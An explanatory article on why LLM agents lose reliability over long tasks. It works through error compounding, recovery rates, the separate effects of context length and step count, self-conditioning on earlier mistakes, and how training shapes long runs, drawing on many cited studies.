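| Errors repaired | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Account right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 693 steps | 223 steps | 37% |
| 50% | 1,386 steps | 446 steps | 61% |
| 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 90% |
| 99% | 69,314 steps | 22,314 steps | 99% |

The horizon depends on the share of errors the agent fails to repair. Repairing 90% of errors lengthens it as much as making a tenth as many. Repairing 10% of errors instead of none lengthens the horizon by only a ninth, while repairing 99% instead of 90% makes it ten times as long.

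This simple model treats repairs as instant. But an agent that misreads entry 400 of the account and notices at entry 450 has to redo some 50 balances, and in other tasks the damage may be permanent by then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run that can pick up an error at any step and then either recover or fail. Its illustrative figures are a 3% chance per step of picking up an error and a 5% chance per step that an existing error becomes fatal. At those rates, a run with no recovery lasts 53 steps on average. If the agent has a 20% chance of recovering at each step after an error, it repairs four errors in five and the average rises to 187 steps. With a 45% chance, it repairs nine in ten and the average is 353 steps.

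Recovery matters even more when errors concentrate on a few steps. If the average error rate in the account is still one in a thousand, but the agent always gets the same entry wrong and all the others right, its chance of completing the account drops from 37% to zero.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on a puzzle where two rows of checkers swap places. They gave the models the solution strategy and made a separate call for each move, showing only the current board, so once a model wrote down a wrong board, later calls had no record of the right one. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when copying a long row of the same colour. Taking a majority vote over several attempts doesn't fix a step like this, because most of the attempts are wrong.

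When o4-mini worked out each move in isolation, it never solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé then had it work out eight moves ahead whenever its attempts at a move disagreed, starting from both the current board and the previous one, and took a vote among the results. The model could then detect a contradiction before committing to a move, and it solved the puzzle 76% of the time. A solution used about 7 million tokens on average, compared with 460,000 for isolated moves.

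Agents doing more ordinary work repair some of their errors without special help, but leave many unrepaired. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop repairs took two steps or fewer, but the longest took 78.

Their counts also show that better recovery can account for part of the progress between models. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run and repaired 45.6% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 and repaired 65.9%. Unrepaired errors therefore fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35, a threefold improvement. Somewhat more than half of that improvement came from making fewer errors, and the rest from repairing a larger share of them.

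Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired all their errors, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Some of this difference may arise because errors are easier to repair on easier tasks. But the results fit the idea that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a run fail.

Smaller models appear to recover less. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later repaired only about 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of extended tool use. In the simple model above, recovery rates between 19% and 66% make the horizon 1.2 to 2.9 times as long as it would be with no recovery, compared with 100 times as long at a 99% recovery rate.

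An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it. A click in the wrong box shows up on the screen, and a broken program may fail its tests. *The Horizon Gap* cites a finding that, without such a signal, models that try to correct their own reasoning don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. The account gives the agent very little sign of an error, since a wrong balance looks just like a right one.

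## Is the cause the length of the text or the number of steps?

As an agent works through the account, the number of entries it has processed and the amount of text it has to read both grow. If it gets a balance wrong near the end, either could be the cause. The difference matters because trimming the text helps only if the amount of text is part of the problem.

To separate the effect of text length from that of the number of steps, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed. This is hard because nearly every step in ordinary work adds text.

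### Single questions about long texts

The early evidence for text length as the cause came from tests that asked a model a single question about a long input. *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that language models make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. Greg Kamradt's popular "needle in a haystack" test hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. Models soon got nearly perfect scores, so *RULER* (2024) added harder tasks, such as following a variable through a chain of assignments or finding the most frequent words. As Liu (2026) sums up the result in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, the lengths that models could use effectively were far below the advertised ones.

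Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave this decline its usual name. Chroma, which makes databases for finding relevant text, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, it kept the question and the needle the same and added only irrelevant text, testing eight text lengths and eleven needle positions. Scores fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's. The better models found even these needles in short texts, so the questions weren't too hard to begin with. Unlike in *Lost in the Middle*, the needle's position made no notable difference.

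The content of the added text also mattered. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and Chroma added distractors, which were similar sentences about, for example, advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order.

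Chroma also asked 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. Every model did much better when it saw only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. In another test, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times with one different word among them, and they got worse as the text grew. This test doesn't show whether the cause is the length or the number of steps, because each extra word to copy is also an extra step.

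Long text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can retrieve the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by taking short problems and inserting up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy usually fell less when the added tokens were blank space instead of essays, but it still fell. They then masked the added tokens, so that the model could not attend to them and only the distance between facts and question changed. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list of 50, accuracy still fell from 97% to 47%.

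Larger commercial models mostly declined less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics.

### Rival statements and neutral filler

Liu argues that the problem is usually what the added text contains. The argument starts from the formula for attention. If the passage with the answer has a matching score of s*, and the other tokens have scores s_j, the passage's share of the model's attention is

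a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Suppose the passage counts as one token and scores 13 points higher than each token of neutral text. It then carries as much weight as e^13, or about 442,000, neutral tokens, so among 32,000 neutral tokens it gets 93% of the attention. Adding one competing token with the same score cuts that to 48%. Cutting it that far with neutral text alone would take over 400,000 more tokens.

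Liu tested this on five small open models with statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When the rest of the text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of other statements about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time without a conflicting statement and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one.

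That comparison is weaker evidence for competition than it looks, because if a text gives two codes for the river and nothing shows which is right, even a perfect reader has to guess. Guessing would be right half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three, which is close to what the models scored. Chroma's distractors are better evidence because a careful reader could rule them out.

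The results with neutral text don't have this problem, and they weaken the case that length alone is harmful. Liu found that masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the token positions, and such gaps don't occur in training, so the masked experiment by Du and colleagues may largely have measured the effect of the gap. Blank space is also unusual input. On general-knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

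Liu's own models had at most 3 billion weights in the retrieval tests, and the longest texts had 32,000 tokens. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested larger models on far longer texts. It gave them puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and padded the input with other puzzles, without their solutions. As the input grew from about 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. For these two models, another 690,000 tokens of largely irrelevant text made little difference to solving a single puzzle. The comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether shorter padding had already lowered accuracy.

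### Agents with long histories

An agent's history usually contains old versions of files, outdated results and abandoned plans that can mislead it, because many of them resemble the information it needs now. In the account, every earlier balance looks like the current one. Liu cites research in which models asked to report the latest value of something did steadily worse as the number of earlier values grew.

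*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read this kind of record. A program simulates an agent that tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, by making guesses, reading feedback on each guess and using search tools. A model then answers questions about the record, which ranges from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40% and GPT-4.1 below 30%, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at 2 million.

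Accuracy also varied widely among records of the same length. The table gives GPT-4.1's results at 128,000 tokens, along with how much text the model had to go through to collect the evidence for an answer:

| Form of the record | Question about | Text needed (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns, long tool results | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many turns, short tool results | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
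| Many turns, short tool results | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few turns, long tool results | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy here varies with the amount of text needed to answer the question. Total length is the same in every row, so it can't explain the differences. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of four averages over different kinds of question. The models were also reading about a run that a program had produced, so the test is weak evidence about the errors they would make while acting.

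*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents that take actions, and it keeps each task's instructions the same while the environment grows. For example, an agent has to enter a student's final exams in a spreadsheet, and in larger versions of the task the student takes more courses. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time when the environment contained 8,000 tokens of information, 34% at 128,000 and 15% at 256,000. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72% to 39% to 21% over the same sizes.

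Zeng and colleagues designed the benchmark to isolate the effect of context length, but more courses usually mean more exams to look up and enter. Most agents made more tool calls as the environment grew, until about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the number of calls levelled off although there was still more to read, so agents were leaving parts of the environment unexplored. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 200,000-token window, and the harness cut the earliest text whenever a run exceeded it. The falling scores therefore reflect the combined effects of longer text, more work and lost information.

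### Web tasks inside a longer history

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that web agents' success can fall from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task sits inside a longer history. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites this result.

Chung and colleagues split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might have to find hotels near an airport, then restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% with nothing inserted to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens. The rate for o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The "below 10%" figure therefore applies to GPT-4.1 but not to every model in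 the study.

The second part of the task required much the same work in both conditions, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. But as well as adding length with the unrelated tasks, Chung and colleagues placed the agent on the website where the last of those tasks had ended, and it had to work out where to return. Success fell sharply as soon as they inserted any history, which is at least as consistent with the change of website as with a gradual effect of length.

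In the study by Albayaydh and colleagues, agents never got back to the right website in 40% to 72% of runs, depending on the model, and these runs made up about half to three-quarters of all failures. These results suggest that failure to retrieve information was a major cause, although the researchers mainly blame lost goals and repeated loops. Often the agent continued the latest inserted task. For instance, an agent that should have gone back to the Six Flags site to find a park map might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp. The inserted history acted like one of Chroma's distractors, but it presented a competing goal rather than a competing fact.

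Cleaner experiments add padding to an agent's input without changing its task. Many of the agents in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) did worse as the padding grew, some sharply by 100,000 tokens. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which each task had exactly four decisions. Accuracy was 100% without padding and 96.25% with about 1,200 tokens of it, a difference of three errors in 80 decisions that could easily be chance. Accuracy was only 75% to 80% with an earlier version of the padding, which happened to introduce a new name for an item.

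Even a loss of just three errors in 80 would be serious in a long run. If the loss were real and errors compounded, an agent would get 20 decisions in a row right only 47% of the time.

### Mittal's three conditions

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the most direct case that the number of steps is the cause. It analyses 10,664 runs by nine models. Six are open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion weights, and the others are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the four kinds of task, the model receives a series of instructions and has to track several account balances, follow a variable through a chain of assignments, or edit a short string of text.

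Mittal gave the models the same tasks of 2 to 32 steps in three ways:

| Condition | What the model sees | Slope per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | One instruction per turn, with all earlier turns | −0.44 |
| Shortened history | One instruction per turn, with recent turns and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Single prompt | All the instructions at once | −0.40 |

The slopes measure the change in the logarithm of the odds of success. A slope of −0.44 means that doubling the number of steps multiplies the odds by e^(−0.44), or 0.64. A model that completes 80% of two-step tasks would then complete 41% of 32-step tasks. With a slope of −0.69 it would complete only 20%, and with −0.40 it would complete 45%. (METR's curve has a slope of the same kind, equal to −b ln 2, which is about −0.55 for GPT-5.)

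Shortening the history made the decline in success steeper. Mittal reasons that it should have made the decline gentler if long text were the cause. Putting everything in one prompt removed the back-and-forth of a conversation, but success still declined at about the same rate, though from a lower starting point. Mittal concludes that the remaining explanation is the number of dependent steps.

The single prompt is good evidence that steps matter. Its thirty-two short instructions probably take up at most about a thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which neutral text noticeably hurts performance. They might still contain competing information, such as old balances, but each old balance exists because an earlier step produced it.

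The shortened history is much weaker evidence that text length is harmless. It removed tokens and information together, so the harm from missing details could have outweighed any benefit from less text. The study had no condition that kept the number of steps the same and put irrelevant text between them. It therefore shows that success declines even when the text is short, but not what would happen to the same tasks inside a 200,000-token history.

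### Shorter histories with newer models

Shortening the history has had quite different results with stronger models. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repairs and conversations with simulated customers. Whenever the text reached a set limit, compaction replaced it with a summary. Across all the limits tested, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

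They also tried compacting the history after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% with compaction and 84.4% with its full history. Tasks needed roughly the same number of actions either way, so shortening the history neither helped nor hurt these models much. Mittal's steeper slope therefore doesn't apply to shortened histories in general. It may reflect weaker models or a carried-over state that left out too much.

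But these results don't show that long histories are harmless either. On the two software benchmarks for which Belcak and colleagues give figures, the median run with a full history peaked at only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so most of those runs had no long history to shorten.

Their tests on long documents give more evidence about whether the amount of text or the number of steps is the cause. A model either received the entire text at once or used command-line tools to read selected parts, which meant less text but more actions. Using the tools changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. If extra steps always did more harm than extra text, accuracy should have fallen. Some of the gain probably comes from the tools themselves, which can search for a phrase or count its occurrences without error.

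Other agents lose accuracy when they keep less of their history. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that the average pass rate fell as the limit on the history shrank, and that agents took more steps than with the full history. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Cutting the text can increase the number of steps, which makes the effects of text length and step count even harder to separate.

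None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The models Mittal tested are small or old by comparison, so the speed of their decline is weak evidence about current agents.

### The collapse by sixteen steps

Mittal's fourth task is closer to an agent's ordinary work. The model has to follow a hidden chain from one point to the next by calling a tool, and it can't plan ahead because each call reveals only the next point. Every model did badly on chains of sixteen steps. These are the results for six of the nine:

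| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Seven of the nine models were perfect at two steps, not eight as Mittal's text states. The figures are rough. All are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at sixteen steps than at four.

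Even so, the larger models' scores fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains, so it should have completed about 75% of sixteen-step ones, but it completed 13%. Llama-3.3-70B should have completed 44% and completed none. Either later steps were harder, or every step was harder in a longer task, as in Zhao's arithmetic chains. The cause could be the growing text, the model's earlier mistakes or something else about long tasks. Mittal used the three conditions only for the other tasks, so this result can't separate the effect of text length from that of the number of steps.

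In Mittal's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal offers this as further evidence that the hazard rate rises during a run, but accuracy would also fall at a constant hazard rate if agents seldom recovered from errors, and Mittal reports that they rarely did. In the account example, once an agent has the wrong balance, its later balances are wrong too. An agent with a constant error rate of one in a thousand would therefore have about 85% of its balances right in the first third and 44% in the last. Measuring the hazard rate would require counting only steps that follow a correct history.

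### A 42% projection from 61% reliability

Mittal also projects agents' success rates on tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks, with 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100. These numbers don't follow from the compounding formula. At the paper's mean reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2%, at 8 steps and practically zero at 100.

Averaging is a likely explanation. If Mittal calculated success for each combination of model and task, then averaged the results, the strongest combinations would keep the average high. For example, if 24% of combinations never fail, 30% have a per-step reliability of 0.94 and 46% have one of 0.19, the mean is still 0.61, but average success is 42% at 8 steps, 29% at 30 and 24% at 100. These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the projections, including those for 15 and 20 steps. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation,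 so the example shows only that averaging could be the reason.

If it is, the 42% describes a collection of models and tasks, not any particular agent. In the invented mixture, 24% of the combinations always succeed at 8 steps, 30% succeed about 61% of the time, and the rest almost never do. Someone who measures an agent's reliability at 0.61 and expects it to complete 42% of eight-step tasks will find that it completes far fewer.

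A mixture would also explain why the slope for full histories is so gentle. If a single agent completes 80% of two-step tasks and has the same chance of failing at each step, it should complete about 3% of 32-step tasks, not the 41% that the slope implies.

### Which failures each cause explains

The number of steps explains failures that happen even when the text is short and the agent can see everything it needs, as in the account example. Trimming the history won't prevent these failures, but having a script do the arithmetic will.

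Text length, or more often the content of a long text, explains failures on tasks with few steps. A model might overlook one clause in 2,000 pages of contracts, or return to the wrong website after a long break. A search agent might fill its window before it finds an answer. In such cases, removing outdated material or giving the agent only the parts it needs helps, even if this adds a few steps.

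In long runs, the effects of text length and number of steps multiply. If a growing history raises the agent's error rate on the account from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, its chance of getting every balance right falls from 37% to 14%. A test with single questions would need more than 20,000 questions in each condition to reliably detect this increase in the error rate. The small, statistically insignificant losses in the padding experiments therefore don't rule out an effect that matters over hundreds of steps.

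Some failures don't depend on text length or step count alone. A history full of the agent's own errors may do more harm than a correct history of the same length. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in histories of fixed length.

When a run fails at one step, replaying that step can help identify the cause. Suppose an agent gets the balance after entry 400 wrong. One can give it entry 400 and the correct previous balance many times, first on their own and then with the whole history included. If the agent usually fails both ways, the entry itself is hard. If it succeeds without the history but fails with it, something in the history is interfering. If it nearly always succeeds both ways, the original error was probably one of the rare errors that any long enough run will contain.

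## How a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes

An agent that misreads entry 400 of the account carries a wrong balance forward, but the compounding formula assumes that it handles entry 401 as reliably as before. This assumption can fail because of an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they found that the models they tested made more errors when their visible history already contained errors.

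### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, without also testing whether they can make one. They therefore gave the models everything the task required. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes down the new total. In their sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, so three turns might go like this:

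| Turn | Word | Calculation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0 + 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | 57 − 64 | −7 |

They measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest change to the total is right, whether or not the previous total was. For example, if the total should change by −64 on turn 3, a model that writes 47 on turn 2 and −17 on turn 3 gets the third turn right. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors, whereas Mittal's within-run figures may also include errors carried over from earlier in the run.

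The first experiments used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the compounding formula, that is an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

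The first turn is probably easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the answer is simply the number in the dictionary. Models were almost perfect at looking up words and at arithmetic when doing each on its own, so neither was the problem. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy fell slowly over the run, though less than in the full task. The hard part seems to be keeping a total up to date while also looking things up.

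Qwen3-32B failed when its standard context window of 32,768 tokens was only about 5% full. The dictionary takes up perhaps 800 tokens, the instructions and examples another 400, and each turn about 25, for a total of roughly 1,600 tokens after 15 turns.

### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history has about the same number of tokens whether its answers are right or wrong, so its length can't explain a difference in accuracy.

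Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled length better but were no less sensitive to errors, and may have been more sensitive.

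Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes because of the same ability that lets it learn from examples in its prompt. A model that sees a few worked examples continues the pattern. If the pattern is a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely to follow, and larger models are generally better at picking up patterns.

The test shows that self-conditioning exists, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the effect is in ordinary runs. A model that makes an error on one turn in twenty produces a history in which 95% of the steps are correct, and many of the test histories had a much higher share of errors. The planted errors also weren't made by the model itself.

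Two simple remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns hid old mistakes, and accuracy rose as the number of visible turns shrank. This works because the model needs only the latest total and the next word, but an agent's work rarely requires so little. Having the model recheck its total on every turn helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the rechecking filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

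### What thinking changes

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Or the software may help by deleting the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. In the thinking they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

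If the second reason is right, the result may not carry over to many agents. At turn 100, every word is still in the context window, so a model can get the right total by adding all the numbers again, without using any earlier answer. But an agent that overwrote the wrong file 50 steps ago can't undo the damage by rereading its instructions.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models still made more mistakes when their earlier turns contained mistakes. This result is harder to interpret because these models stop reasoning if their earlier turns contain no reasoning, so Sinha and colleagues had to use a program to generate fake reasoning for those turns, including the mistakes.

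Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. They raised the number of words per turn to find the most that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 at most |

These 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, but the underlying error rates were already small. If errors compound, GPT-5's limit corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 1,900. At GPT-5's rate, an agent would get all 1,000 entries of the account right about 90% of the time. The account may be harder, though, because the bank's refusals force the model to go through the entries one by one, whereas it can add a list of numbers in any order.

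The running sum is an artificial task, and doing well on it doesn't guarantee success at real work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. Under task accuracy, a run also counts as failed even if the model corrects its total one turn later.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that it resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In most of these runs, the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. This doesn't show that self-conditioning caused the failures, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it has no better idea, and nobody replayed the runs with the mistakes removed.

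### Carried errors and copied answers

Nobody appears to have published results of the running-sum test for the leading models of 2026. Several studies of related effects, some with newer models, show that a mistake in the history can do harm in more than one way.

The simplest way one mistake leads to more is that the model carries a wrong value forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a list of records without thinking and number each one. Counting was so easy that the model made no errors in it over 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the history by 10, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

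In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each message, which caused counter errors in 15 of 20 runs. Repeating the true count every time prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder just after the first error was much less reliable. The counter then stayed right for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The context window was never full in any of these experiments. The reminders came from a program that knew the right count, and in practice an agent usually has no such source.

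A model can also copy its earlier wrong answer when it faces the same problem again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation in which they seemed to have answered a question wrongly, then asked the same question again. On problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy. In tests of three small models, one earlier wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the subject, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

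Most of the harm to small models came from repeating an earlier wrong answer. On a science test with four options per question, seven small models were shown the same wrong option chosen ten times. When they then answered wrongly, they picked that option at least 75% of the time, whereas picking randomly among the three wrong options would select it a third of the time. Repetition can't explain the running-sum result in the same way, because the right answer there changes every turn.

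Thinking doesn't reliably prevent this kind of harm. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models by showing them a failed solution to a problem and asking them to check it before writing their own. The table gives simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all:

| Model | No earlier attempt | One failed attempt in view |
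|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The open models' scores fell a great deal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points. On 60 problems, a drop that small could be chance, but if it is real, it would matter over a long task.

Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not solve the problem. On a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions were still structurally closer to the failed one than solutions written from scratch were. GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate even when it had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, though two of Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly recovered then. Repeatedly asking GPT-OSS-20B to improve its last answer lowered its accuracy, while taking a majority vote over fresh attempts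 raised it.

Unlike in the running sum, these models had to read the bad work closely to check it, which probably explains the difference. Thinking seems to help most when a model can go back to the original material and ignore its earlier answers. It may also improve recovery in general. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on problems that reward step-by-step work, but the rate on one set of visual puzzles was still only 23%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

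It is unclear how much of this applies to the newest agents. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) than any other model tested, but it still failed 40 of the 77. The benchmark doesn't separate failures caused by an earlier mistake from those with other causes, such as running out of the three hours allowed.

### Gemini and Pokémon

A long-running game is a natural example of an agent continuing its own record. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game *Pokémon Blue* and streamed its play. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and the second took 406.5 hours with a fixed harness.

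Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, still far below the window's limit of over a million, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. It is consistent with a model continuing the pattern it sees, but the growing length of the history could also explain it, and nobody compared it with an equally long history of sensible play.

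The agent also had to cope with setbacks it had hallucinated. Hallucinations seem to have become rarer in the second run, when the model was told to act as someone who had never played the game. This may have made it rely less on half-remembered facts from its training. Starting with fewer false beliefs should help a lot in a run of hundreds of hours, because an invented fact in the record can persist, as Serval's planted counter did.

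### How training affects long runs

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token in existing text. Suppose a page of sums has three wrong answers among the first ten. Whoever wrote it was probably careless, so a good predictor should expect more wrong answers further down. This training therefore teaches a model to continue a text the way it began. It also gives the model little practice with its own mistakes, because people wrote almost all of the text it learns from.

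In reinforcement learning on whole tasks, the model makes its own attempts, mistakes included, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If the model writes a wrong balance at entry 400, the attempt can succeed only if the model goes back and fixes it, so training strengthens the habit of going back. This is a plausible reason thinking models did better on the running sum, but Sinha and colleagues did not test it separately from the effect of deleting earlier thinking.

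A single reward at the end becomes a weak signal when the run is long, partly because success may be too rare. A model that makes one error per hundred entries and never repairs any completes the account correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. Cheng and colleagues used a common method that makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all eight fail, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. On the account, only about one in 2,900 groups of eight would include a success.

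The other difficulty is identifying which step caused a failure. If an attempt fails because of one bad step in 1,000, a penalty at the end makes the 999 good steps less likely too. Over enough attempts, the good steps become more likely overall because they also appear in the successes, but the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the run.

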